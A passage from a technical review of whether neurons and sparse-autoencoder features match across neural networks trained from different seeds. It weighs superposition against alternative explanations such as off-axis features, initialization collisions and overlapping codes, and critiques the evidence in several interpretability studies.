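Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked at when these neurons appear. They compared five seeds of GPT2-small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training. They used 5 million tokens, a twentieth as many as Gurnee and colleagues, and counted matches separately for each pair of models before averaging:

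| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Excess correlation above 0.5 | Excess correlation above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the usual threshold, the share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint was already about five-sixths of the share at the last. Most universal neurons must therefore appear during the first quarter of training, before the first checkpoint. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This rate was over 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early-middle layers.

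This fits the idea that training determines early on which important features get their own neurons. But neurons may keep their roles for many reasons, and the study does not compare universal neurons with equally stable neurons that do not match across runs.

In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the share of matching neurons, and raising it to 0.6 more than halves it. There is no sign of the two separate groups, matching and non-matching, that the abrupt changes in the phase diagram might suggest. However, if real features vary widely in importance and frequency, neurons could have every degree of purity, and their correlations would then vary smoothly too.

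Nandan and colleagues also tested whether universal neurons matter to the model by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, which supports the prediction that matching neurons carry important features. Removing the non-universal neurons had little effect, but this result is hard to accept as described. Non-universal neurons make up about 95% of the total, so if a model could lose all of them with little effect, nearly all the neurons in these layers would be useless. The result would make more sense if they had removed only a sample as a control.

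### Larger models and images

Gurnee and colleagues could not say whether the share keeps falling in larger models, because training several seeds of a large language model is expensive. Dravid and colleagues instead compared existing models from different families. They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, in both language and image models. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the share falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches, with no consistent trend.

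They explain this with a mathematical version of the argument that important features get their own neurons. For the r-th most important feature, they define an isolation score s, which compares how much of the best neuron's variance comes from that feature with how much comes from all the others. A score of 1 means that the feature accounts for half the variance, and they require a score above some threshold greater than 1 for a match. The network divides a fixed total of isolation, proportional to its number of neurons N, among the features so as to maximise

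the sum of importance(r) × log(1 + s(r)) over all features r

The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less and less. If importance falls with rank as 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1, the best allocation is

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The number of features above the threshold then grows as N^(1/β).

Suppose β is 2 and the total isolation equals the number of neurons. In a network with 10,000 neurons, the cutoff is about 101, and about 71 features each account for more than half of a neuron's variance. With a million neurons, the cutoff is about 1,001, and the number of such features is about 708. A hundred times as many neurons give only about ten times as many potential matches, because much of the extra capacity makes the top features even cleaner.

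The model can produce any exponent below 1 with a suitable β, so the observed exponents are weak evidence for it. The model also assumes two of the premises in question: that features outnumber neurons at every size, and that different networks mix the less important features differently.

A more useful prediction of superposition is that as networks grow, matching neurons should become more monosemantic while the others remain mixed. In the Pythia models, matching neurons aligned more closely with a small set of output tokens as model size increased, while the average for the others stayed near zero on the same measure. For image models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether they shared one coherent visual feature. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among matching neurons and fell among the others.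 This is an indirect test, since a neuron's top images can look coherent even if it responds weakly to many other things.

In a more demanding check, Dravid and colleagues used the activity of a single neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. The neuron responded to JavaScript and matched a neuron in another model family. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed functions and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. A non-matching neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This comparison involved only one neuron of each kind.

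In larger Pythia models, the matching neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the text. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, so more exposure to code cannot explain this. Larger models may have enough neurons to isolate rarer features, as the cutoff rank in the mathematical model implies.

The counts of matching neurons are harder to reconcile with the results from different seeds. In Gurnee and colleagues' data, GPT2-medium has nearly three times as many neurons as GPT2-small but fewer universal ones. The two studies define a match differently, and models from different families also differ in training data and architecture, which could prevent matches for reasons unrelated to superposition. The falling share that Dravid and colleagues report may therefore differ from the share larger models would show across seeds.

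## Other causes of mismatched neurons

A layer can have neurons that respond to several features and differ between training runs even if it has more neurons than features. The feature directions may not align with individual neurons, two features may come to share a neuron early in training, or training may reach overlapping codes more easily than codes that give each feature its own neuron. If one of these causes most of the mismatch, unmatched neurons are poor evidence that a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

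### Features off the neuron axes

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if the features aren't aligned with the neuron axes, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out. If their orientation differs between seeds, the neurons won't match even though the subspaces will.

We should expect mismatched neurons in layers without privileged axes, such as the linear hidden layer of the toy autoencoder. A ReLU should discourage them, but perhaps only weakly. As the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, rare features seldom interfere with each other, so there is little pressure to put them on separate neurons, and regularisation or training noise may outweigh that pressure.

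Two ReLU neurons can represent two features that don't align with them. If the features lie 45 degrees off the neuron axes, feature 1 alone at strength x gives activations (0.71x, 0.71x). Feature 2 alone gives (0, 0.71x) because the ReLU sets its negative value to zero. The next layer can still recover the strength of either one. For feature 1, it multiplies the first activation by 1.41. For feature 2, it subtracts the first activation from the second and multiplies the result by 1.41.

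This fails only if both features are present. If each is 0 or 1 and present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with zero for features on the axes and 2p if both features are ignored. Storing the features off the axes therefore produces 5% of the error of ignoring them when each is present on one input in twenty, and 0.1% when each is present on one input in a thousand.

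The example also shows that the ReLU undoes part of the rotation. The first neuron correlates at 0.97 with its counterpart in a network whose features lie on the axes, and the second correlates at 0.71 with its own counterpart.

Sometimes neurons mix inputs because the task calls for it. To multiply x by y, a network can approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 with ReLU neurons and subtract the second from the first. These neurons respond to both x and y, even though there are only two inputs to represent. But we would expect networks trained from every seed to need sums and differences of this kind, so these polysemantic neurons might match quite well across runs.

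The post does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### Rotating trained layers

If any orientation worked equally well, we could rotate a trained layer and retrain the later layers without losing accuracy. Brown, Vyas and Bansal tested this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy, multiplied the first layer's pre-activations by a random rotation, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

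Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, more so in deeper layers.

This is strong evidence that an arbitrary orientation of a trained layer does not work equally well, but weaker evidence that only a few orientations work. A random rotation mixes every neuron with every other, which is a much larger change than turning two rare features by 45 degrees. The layer was also frozen, so it couldn't adjust its thresholds to the new axes, whereas a layer trained along those axes from the start could have.

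In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams compared two trained networks. They contrasted a "convergent basis" hypothesis, that different runs arrive at similar neurons, with an "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, that runs share a subspace but its axes are oriented at random in each run. If the arbitrary basis hypothesis were true, rotating one network would not, on average, change how well its neurons matched the other's.

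The match between seeds fell gradually as one network was rotated, in both an early and a late convolutional layer. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and when one had learned CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100. Comparing different architectures required a version of one-to-one matching that handles layers of unequal size by letting a neuron divide its match among several partners.

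The result counts against a purely random orientation, but the neurons could produce it without being similar in detail. Suppose one shared factor, such as an image's contrast, raises the activity of every neuron in both networks and accounts for a fifth of each neuron's variance. Every neuron then correlates at 0.2 with every neuron in the other network, even if they have nothing else in common. After a random rotation, the factor raises some coordinates and lowers others, so the average correlation drops to about zero. ReLU neurons never have negative outputs, so a shared factor of this kind seems likely.

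Together, the two studies make it unlikely that rotation alone explains mismatched neurons in layers with a ReLU. They do not distinguish superposition from the remaining explanations, in which the axes also matter.

### Collisions at the start of training

Two features can end up on one neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, calls this incidental polysemanticity. Because the initial weights are random, one neuron responds to a given feature slightly more strongly than the other neurons do, and training strengthens that response. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, it may end up representing both, even when many other neurons are unused.

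Their toy model is an autoencoder much like the one that Elhage and colleagues introduced, but with a penalty on the total activation of the hidden layer. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate, while the benefit of representing a feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones. So for each feature, weights above some threshold grow and the rest shrink. The threshold rises as the feature becomes better represented, until only one neuron still represents it.

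With n features and m neurons, two given features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time their weights have the same sign, and interference pushes one feature off the neuron. Otherwise their weights have opposite signs and they can share the neuron permanently, as an antipodal pair. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so we expect about n²/4m shared neurons. For 256 features, this gives:

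| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 13% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 1% |

In experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula closely. With 256 features, a layer would need 64 neurons per feature to bring the expected number of collisions down to one.

These shared neurons would rarely match across seeds. In a layer with 256 neurons, two features that share a neuron in one run have a 1 in 512 chance of sharing one in another run.

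However, the toy inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron didn't increase the loss. If features can occur together, training favors separating them, though only weakly if they are rare. In the table, this kind of mixing also quickly becomes less common as layers get wider, so it can't easily explain mismatch that persists in very wide layers.

### Overlapping codes

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 ReLU neurons on a logical formula. The input was 16 true-or-false variables in eight pairs, and the correct answer was "true" if both variables in at least one pair were true. Eight neurons, one per pair, would have been enough.

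The network detected each pair of variables with several neurons. One pair used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, another used 0, 6, 8 and 14, and a third used 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Neuron 4 responded to four different pairs. A false alarm on one neuron had little effect because two pairs shared only a few neurons, and other neurons lowered the output when only one variable in a pair was true.

Adler and colleagues conjecture that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber clean codes, in which each pair has its own neuron. A rough count makes this plausible. With eight pairs and 16 neurons, there are about 500 million clean codes. If each pair instead uses a different set of four neurons, there are about 10²⁶ codes. Even if only one in a billion of these worked, the working ones would still outnumber the clean codes by more than a hundred million to one.

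The number of solutions of each kind does not by itself determine which kind training finds, because training does not sample solutions uniformly. A much larger range of initial weights might lead to a clean solution than to any one overlapping solution. Adler and colleagues say their hypothesis needs more evidence or a proof.

It is also debatable whether this network had more neurons than features. It had 16 neurons for eight pairs, but some neurons detected incomplete pairs. If we count the incomplete pairs or the 16 input variables as features, there is no longer an obvious surplus of neurons.

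If the conjecture is right, two runs with different seeds should usually learn different codes. The number of overlapping codes also grows faster with width than the number of clean ones, so adding neurons would not help the runs match.

### Equal loss with different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) give the clearest evidence that a layer can mix features even when it has enough neurons to represent them separately. They randomly compressed 512 sparse features, about eight of which were present in each input, into 64 dimensions and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all the features, tested one at a time.

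Models trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the lowest learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, like the universal neurons in GPT-2. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting all the biases near −1 and letting them decay slowly towards zero during the first half of training. The resulting models were highly monosemantic at every learning rate and had about the same loss.

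So the number of features per neuron does not determine how mixed the neurons are. If we used each recipe to train two networks from different seeds, the negative-bias pair should have around 500 matching neurons and the low-learning-rate pair far fewer, even though all four networks would have the same features, number of neurons and loss. Jermyn and colleagues did not compare neurons between seeds, so this is still a prediction.

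However, the neurons still had to separate 512 features from an input with only 64 dimensions, and even the most monosemantic models had about as many polysemantic neurons as input dimensions (65 for 64 dimensions, and 33 for 32). When the features present at once outnumbered the input dimensions two to one, almost no neurons were monosemantic. Neurons in a language model may have a similar problem, since their input vector probably also holds more features than it has dimensions.

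Whether the losses are equal also depends on the task. When Jermyn and colleagues trained models to output absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions had lower loss. Many mixtures may therefore be equally good for recovering features but not equally good for computing new ones.

### Wider layers

If a shortage of neurons causes the mismatch, adding neurons should reduce it. Brown and colleagues made ResNet-20, a small image classifier, up to 32 times wider and compared two training runs at each width. The average correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant and well below 1.

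This is a problem for the superposition account. Suppose the original layers stored eight features per neuron. If the number of features stayed the same, the widest layers would have four neurons per feature and no need to mix features within a neuron.

The score should rise as the number of neurons per feature grows, even if the spare neurons went to features at random. Some features would then have more copies in one network than in the other, and the extra copies would have no partner. If every neuron carried one randomly chosen feature, about 48% of neurons would have a partner when there was an average of one neuron per feature, 72% when there were four and 86% when there were sixteen.

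Earlier researchers reordered one network's neurons to fit another's, averaged the two networks' weights, and found that the averaged network lost little accuracy if the layers were wide enough. This seemed to show that wide networks match, but Brown and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement from widening comes from wide networks tolerating noise better. They found that widening also helped when they did not reorder the neurons, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

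A defender of superposition can reply that wider layers store more features. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the number of features per neuron stays the same, and the match between neurons should stay low. This is possible because networks drop the least valuable features when they lack room, and a wider layer could keep them.

But the reply requires a network 32 times as wide to learn 32 times as many features, and it's not obvious that CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 50,000 training images, has that many worth learning. The reply also conflicts with the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that CKA between seeds may rise in wider networks because compression is weaker. Weaker compression means fewer features per neuron, but the reply assumes that number stays the same. If the reply is right, the rise in CKA would need another cause, such as a few strong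 features.

Deciding between these possibilities would require measuring the number of features per neuron at each width. Shi and colleagues define a suitable measure called the packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. If the packing degree fell below one as layers widened while the neuron match stayed flat, a shortage of neurons could not be the main cause of the mismatch. If it stayed well above one, the reply would be much more convincing.

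Nobody has a reliable way to count the features of a trained image classifier, so it would be easier to use a task where the number is set in advance. Jermyn and colleagues used a toy task of this kind and found that models with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. With 512 features, adding neurons beyond 512 barely improved the loss but kept increasing the number of monosemantic neurons. Comparing seeds in the same experiment would show whether the number of neurons that match across seeds also rises. A more realistic version could use images generated from a known set of properties.

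### Mismatch inherited from earlier layers

Brown and colleagues also trained one network, copied its early layers into a second network, froze them there, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks of layers made the later neurons match significantly better. This worked for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

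If each layer's own initial weights determined how it mixes features, the later layers should have mixed theirs differently despite receiving the same inputs. The improvement in matching suggests that much of their mismatch comes from the layers below. If so, the seed matters most in the first few layers, and later layers mostly build on what those layers learn.

However, these networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The frozen blocks' activations therefore carry forward into the later layers, which may match partly because they contain the same numbers. Brown and colleagues made the skip path of a ResNet fully linear and got similar results, but they did not remove it. Repeating the experiment without skip connections, or measuring only neurons inside the later blocks, would be a clearer test.

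### When hard tasks force neurons to match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) ask instead when neurons have to match. They propose that a harder task has fewer good solutions, so networks that solve it should be more alike.

Their first theorem assumes that the pre-activations of two ReLU networks are related by an invertible linear map (plus a constant) at each of two adjacent layers. A ReLU neuron's output bends where its pre-activation crosses zero. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of these outputs, so they bend at the same network inputs, and an invertible linear map can't remove a bend. The two networks must therefore bend at the same inputs. Since the pre-activations before the ReLU are also linearly related, each neuron that causes a bend in one network must be a rescaled copy of a neuron in the other.

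This applies only to neurons that the network uses, meaning that the data make them cross zero and the next layer gives them some weight. If the task cannot be solved to a given loss with fewer than m used neurons, and the layer has d neurons, then

share of matching neurons ≥ m/d

If a task needs 80 neurons in a layer of 100, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% match. If the layer were 32 times wider and the task still needed 80, the guarantee would drop to 2.5%. More neurons could still match, so a match rate that stays flat as width increases, like the one in ResNet-20, does not contradict the theorem.

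A second theorem assumes a linear match at only one late layer. If two networks without redundant neurons match linearly at that layer, then the neurons in the layers before it must match too, except for rare settings of the weights. This seems to rule out two networks whose neurons are different but equally good mixtures of the same features.

The four-feature networks from earlier show how superposition can still cause neurons to mismatch despite the theorem. Let each feature be 0 or 1 and present with probability p. The networks' recovered features differ only when certain pairs occur together, so the mean squared difference is about 8p². But a linear map from one network's neurons leaves about 2p of the other's variance unexplained. The mismatch between neurons is therefore about 1/(4p) times the mismatch between recovered features, or 5 times if each feature is present on one input in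 twenty and 250 times if it is present on one in a thousand. Yamins and Nayebi have an approximate version of the theorem that allows errors to grow from each layer to the one before it. They do not calculate how much the errors grow in real networks, and with sparse features the growth could be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

The theory is useful mainly because it narrows down the possible causes when neurons don't match. In GPT2-medium, where few neurons match, either the layers do not match well linearly, which we would expect under superposition, or the task needs only a small share of the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real tasks often need a moderate or high share, because language models keep improving as they get larger, but nobody has measured that share.

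Yamins and Nayebi reproduce some evidence for good linear matches from Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. A linear map predicted one network from another quite well before each nonlinearity but much less well after it. If the layers held many more features than neurons, mixed in unrelated ways in each network, the prediction should have been poor before the nonlinearity too. But as with other subspace scores, a good average may hide disagreement about rare features.

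The theory and the superposition account also predict different effects of task difficulty. The theory guarantees more matches if a harder task forces a layer to use more of its neurons, whereas under the superposition account, a task that adds features without adding neurons should increase superposition and leave fewer neurons matching. Training several seeds at a fixed width on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes would allow a comparison of these predictions with fairly little compute.

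### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could apply to the same network. Unit match alone can't distinguish them, because most can produce a low score. Measuring both unit match and subspace match as layers widen would be more informative. If neurons still disagreed in very wide layers while a linear map worked almost perfectly, including for rare features, overlapping codes would be a more likely explanation than a shortage of neurons.

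The predictions below assume that the task and the number of features stay fixed:

| Explanation | Wider layers | Sparser features | Rotating one network's neurons | Subspace match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | Match rises | Match falls | Match falls if some neurons are pure | Partial |
| Features off the neuron axes | Little change | Match falls | No change | Complete |
| Collisions at the start of training | Match rises | Match falls, as sharing costs less | Match falls | Nearly complete in wide layers |
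| More overlapping codes than clean ones | Little change, or match falls | Unclear | Little change | Nearly complete |
| Equal-loss solutions | Match rises if training finds clean solutions | Match rises if training is long enough | Match falls if most neurons are pure | Nearly complete |
| Hard tasks force agreement | Guaranteed share falls | Guarantee weakens | Match falls | Assumed before the nonlinearity |
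| Observed in trained image networks | Nearly constant | No direct test | Match falls | Good for the strongest directions, poor for many others |

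## Whether recovered features match better than neurons

If two networks hold the same features in different mixtures, undoing the mixtures should reveal the shared features. Researchers can test this in trained networks by estimating each network's features, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and comparing those estimates across seeds instead of comparing neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

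An SAE rewrites a layer's activation vector y as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, it computes

f = ReLU((y − c)E + b)

ŷ = fD + c

where f lists the activations of the latents, each row of D is the direction of one latent, E is the encoder matrix, and b and c are biases. The network under study stays fixed while training adjusts the SAE to minimise

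loss = the average over inputs of ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (the sum of the latents in f)

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps latent activity low. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.

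If this works, the rows of D are the rows of the mixing matrix A in some order, and f holds the feature values. The four-feature example shows why it might. Network a has neurons z1 − z2 and z3 − z4, so a single active feature of strength x gives (x, 0), (−x, 0), (0, x) or (0, −x). If the SAE has one latent for each of these four directions, it needs only one active latent, with activation x. A dictionary turned by 45 degrees reconstructs the activations equally well, but it needs two latents at 0.71x each, which total 1.41x. The penalty is therefore lower when the latents align with the directions of the features.

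In network b, with neurons z1 − z3 and z2 − z4, an SAE would learn the same four directions, but they would stand for different features. The direction (0, 1) carries z3 in network a and z2 in network b. This doesn't matter if we pair latents by their activations, because each latent still follows one feature. If every feature is 0 or 1 and independent of the others, the permutation scores are:

| Each feature present on | Neurons | Ideal latents |
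|---|---|---|
| 20% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The latents fall short of 1 because different pairs of features cancel in the two networks.

### Recovery with a known mixing matrix

The perfect score that Longon and colleagues derive from compressed sensing depends on the restricted isometry property. If at most K features are active on any input, both mixing matrices must satisfy

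(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zA‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every list of feature values z with at most K nonzero entries. They require δ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so mixing may change the squared length of a sparse list by at most 41%.

Such a condition allows recovery because two different lists with at most K active features each can't produce the same activations. If they did, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and A would map it to zero. But A nearly preserves the length of every such difference, so it can't map a nonzero one to zero.

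The condition therefore has to hold for lists with 2K nonzero entries, not only K as Longon and colleagues write it. With K = 1, two features with the same direction would satisfy their version, because each keeps its length, but no method could tell them apart. The correction doesn't undermine their general point.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Antipodal pairs violate it, because A maps two equally active features in a pair to zero. We can still recover the features from most inputs because they are sparse and never negative, but the theorem does not use the second property. So the theorem does not cover the arrangement that appeared most often in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

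The theorem does not cover SAEs either, because it assumes an exact recovery method. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimisation can work with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of active features, while a single linear map that handles every combination needs nearly the square of that number. An SAE's encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, is more powerful than a linear map but much less powerful than sparse optimisation. Bricken and colleagues see this limitation as partly an advantage, since a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

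### Learning the mixing matrix

An even larger gap is that compressed sensing takes A as given, whereas an SAE also has to learn the feature directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this as sparse dictionary learning, a harder problem with its own conditions. The order and scale of the features are always ambiguous, but neither affects a permutation score. Features that don't vary separately are a more serious problem. For example, two features that always occur together at the same strength look exactly like one feature.

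The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a layer stores "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog activates both. With the true dictionary, a dog activates two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. An SAE can instead learn one latent for dogs, pointing halfway between the two directions, and use the "animal" latent only for other animals. A dog then activates one latent at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty and reconstructs the layer equally well. This error can arise because the SAE has to learn A, whereas someone who already knew A would recover "animal" and "dog" correctly.

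Liu and colleagues ran simulations that separate the two problems. Their inputs had 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at once. In the supervised version, they trained a mixing matrix and a TopK encoder together, from different seeds, to reproduce the known features. They then used linear regression to predict one system's activations from the features recovered from the other. R² stayed near 1 when the number of neurons exceeded k ln(F/k), which is about 111 neurons for 32 active features and 177 for 64. Regression on the raw activations did worse.

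This result tests less than it might seem. The activations being predicted are exact weighted sums of the true features, so perfect recovery guarantees an R² of 1. The experiment does show that a simple encoder can recover the features when training can adapt the mixture to suit the encoder.

In the unsupervised version, the SAE received only the activations and had to learn the mixing matrix from them. Its score was well above that of the raw activations and came close to the supervised score once there were enough neurons. But Liu and colleagues gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were features, and also gave it the number of active features. The features had no hierarchy, such as dogs being a kind of animal. Researchers can't count on any of these conditions in a trained network. Even with synthetic features, individual latents can differ between SAE seeds. *Unstable Features,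 Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this happens although the SAEs recover the features' shared subspace.

### Toy models from two seeds

Longon and colleagues applied SAEs to the toy models described earlier, which have 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each model, then compared the two seeds on inputs the SAEs had not seen. Comparing latents instead of neurons raised the match considerably in the models with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it in those with 8.

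The improvement was clearest at 32 neurons, where both models stored nearly all the features and the score approached 1. Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to errors in the SAEs and limits on what they can disentangle. Cancellation could also contribute, because if the models stored these features in antipodal pairs, even ideal latents would match at only about 0.95.

They suspect that the score fell at 8 neurons because the two models stored few of the same features. This is plausible, and the low score would then partly reflect a real difference between the models. A model with 8 neurons also probably stores far fewer than 64 features, so an SAE with 64 latents has more than it needs. The extra latents may split or duplicate features in ways that depend on the seed.

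As a check, Longon and colleagues compared the latents with the true features and found that the latents followed the features better than the neurons did at all three sizes, including 8. So SAEs can get closer to each network's features without making two networks look more alike. That is reassuring, because a method that raised the match whatever the networks had stored would be useless here.

### Image classifiers from two seeds

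Longon and colleagues then trained two kinds of image classifier on ImageNet from different seeds: ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They trained SAEs on an intermediate and a deep layer of each network and compared the seeds on 50,000 validation images:

| Network | Layer | Match after replacing neurons with latents |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Intermediate | Lower |
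| ResNet50 | Deep | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | Intermediate | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | Deep | Higher, by more than in the intermediate layer |

They argue that deeper layers hold more complex and sparser features, which favour superposition, while the intermediate ResNet layer may have so little superposition that the SAE's errors lower the score more than undoing it raises the score. This could be right, but they inferred the amount of superposition from the change in the score, so the same change can't also confirm the explanation. Their error estimates come from splitting the inputs into five parts, which doesn't show how much the result would vary with other pairs of seeds.

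The ViT results are harder to interpret because the activations are the outputs of MLP blocks. In a standard vision transformer, these outputs come from a linear layer with no elementwise nonlinearity after it, so the axes are barely privileged. Neurons could therefore fail to match across runs because of rotation alone, which an SAE can also correct.

The deep ResNet layer is better evidence because its activations come just before a ReLU, which makes the axes privileged. But a higher match between latents than between neurons doesn't show that features outnumber neurons, because SAEs can also separate features that training has mixed for other reasons.

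Longon and colleagues tested whether a larger and sparser code alone would raise the score. They gave one network an SAE with random weights and matched its latents to the trained latents of the other network. This control cannot test whether two trained SAEs agree because they share the same inductive biases, since one of its SAEs is untrained.

### Regression from latents

A linear map can undo a rotation but usually not superposition, so linear regression distinguishes the two better than matching does. Under superposition, one network's SAE latents should predict the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons do. If the networks differed only by a rotation, the latents would predict no better than the neurons.

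Longon and colleagues found that recovered features generally matched better than neurons in both the toy models and the image classifiers. This test needs an SAE only for the network making the prediction, so the result cannot come from two SAEs imposing the same structure on both networks.

They ran a similar test with brain data, using one standard pretrained copy of each classifier to predict fMRI responses in the human visual cortex. In one subject, latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The patterns were similar in three other subjects.

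These improvements could also have another explanation. Latents are nonlinear functions of the neurons, and regression can often do better with a larger set of nonlinear predictors. Latents could therefore also help regression account for the nonlinear differences that *Representation biases* described, which do not depend on superposition.

Longon and colleagues used regression to predict one SAE's latents from another's, and the result went against the argument. The regression usually did worse than regression from neurons to neurons, and only the toy models with 32 neurons improved. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, it would have scored close to 1.

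Latents can match better than neurons one-to-one and still score lower with regression. For example, neurons might score 0.3 with one-to-one matching and 0.8 with regression, while latents score 0.5 and 0.7 (these numbers are invented). Longon and colleagues suggest that errors in the SAEs affect both measures, but that the neurons' one-to-one match starts so low that even an imperfect SAE improves it. Errors in both SAEs also compound, and the many redundant latents may make regression harder.

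Real differences between the networks may also contribute. Regression can predict a mixed neuron well from its one common feature while missing all its rare ones. Once an SAE has separated the features, a rare latent counts as much as a common one in an average over latents. If two seeds share mainly common features, the average will fall. Plotting each latent's score against how often it is active would test this by showing whether the failures are concentrated among rare latents.

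### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues also tested two pretrained networks: DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. (Their abstract also mentions language models, but all their experiments on pretrained networks use vision models.) For each of 630 pairs of layers, they used linear regression to predict the second layer's activations, once from the first layer's activations and once from its latents. The latents predicted them better for most pairs, on images that had not been used to fit the SAEs or the regressions.

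The problem is how they trained the SAEs. Both layers shared one set of latents, and the loss had four terms:

loss = the sum, over all choices of i and j from a and b, of the error in reconstructing layer i's activations from layer j's latents

Two of these terms train each layer's latents to reconstruct the other layer. The evaluation then measures how well one layer's latents predict the other layer's activations, which is very close to what training optimised. This effectively compares a nonlinear predictor trained for the task with a linear one. The nonlinear predictor should do better whenever the relationship between the layers is partly nonlinear. Superposition would make the relationship partly nonlinear, but so would other differences in how the layers compute their features. Testing on new images rules out simple overfitting but doesn't remove the nonlinear predictor's advantage.

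Liu and colleagues also used the SAEs' reconstructions as targets in place of the real activations. They call this a positive control because the reconstructions are in superposition by construction. Latents again did better in most pairs. This result confirms that the method can detect superposition, but not that the original activations are in superposition.

The experiment is also only loosely related to seeds, because DINO and CLIP differ in their training objectives. Many of the comparisons may not be between the two models at all. Every possible pairing of 36 sets of activations gives exactly 630 pairs. If both models have twelve layers, with two sets of activations per layer from CLIP and one from DINO, only 288 of those pairs would be between the two models. The other 342 would compare activations from different places in the same network.

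A fairer test would train the SAEs separately and match their latents afterwards. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, includes such a control. For each latent in one model's separate SAE, it finds the most correlated latent in the other model's SAE, and several latents can share a partner. This matching is the most favorable to separate training, because no one-to-one pairing could score higher. If the shared dictionary still agreed better, the difference would measure how much joint training increases agreement, but it wouldn't show whether joint training finds common features more reliably or forces agreement where there is none.

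### Language models

In the best-known comparison of features and neurons across seeds, Bricken and colleagues trained two very small language models, each a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, that differed only in their seeds. They trained a separate SAE with 4,096 latents on each model, using 8 billion activation vectors, and paired every latent of one SAE with the most correlated latent of the other. The median correlation was 0.72 for the latents and 0.46 for the neurons.

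The shared variance is about 52% for latents and 21% for neurons. These neurons come after a ReLU, so they have privileged axes, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be in a layer without privileged axes.

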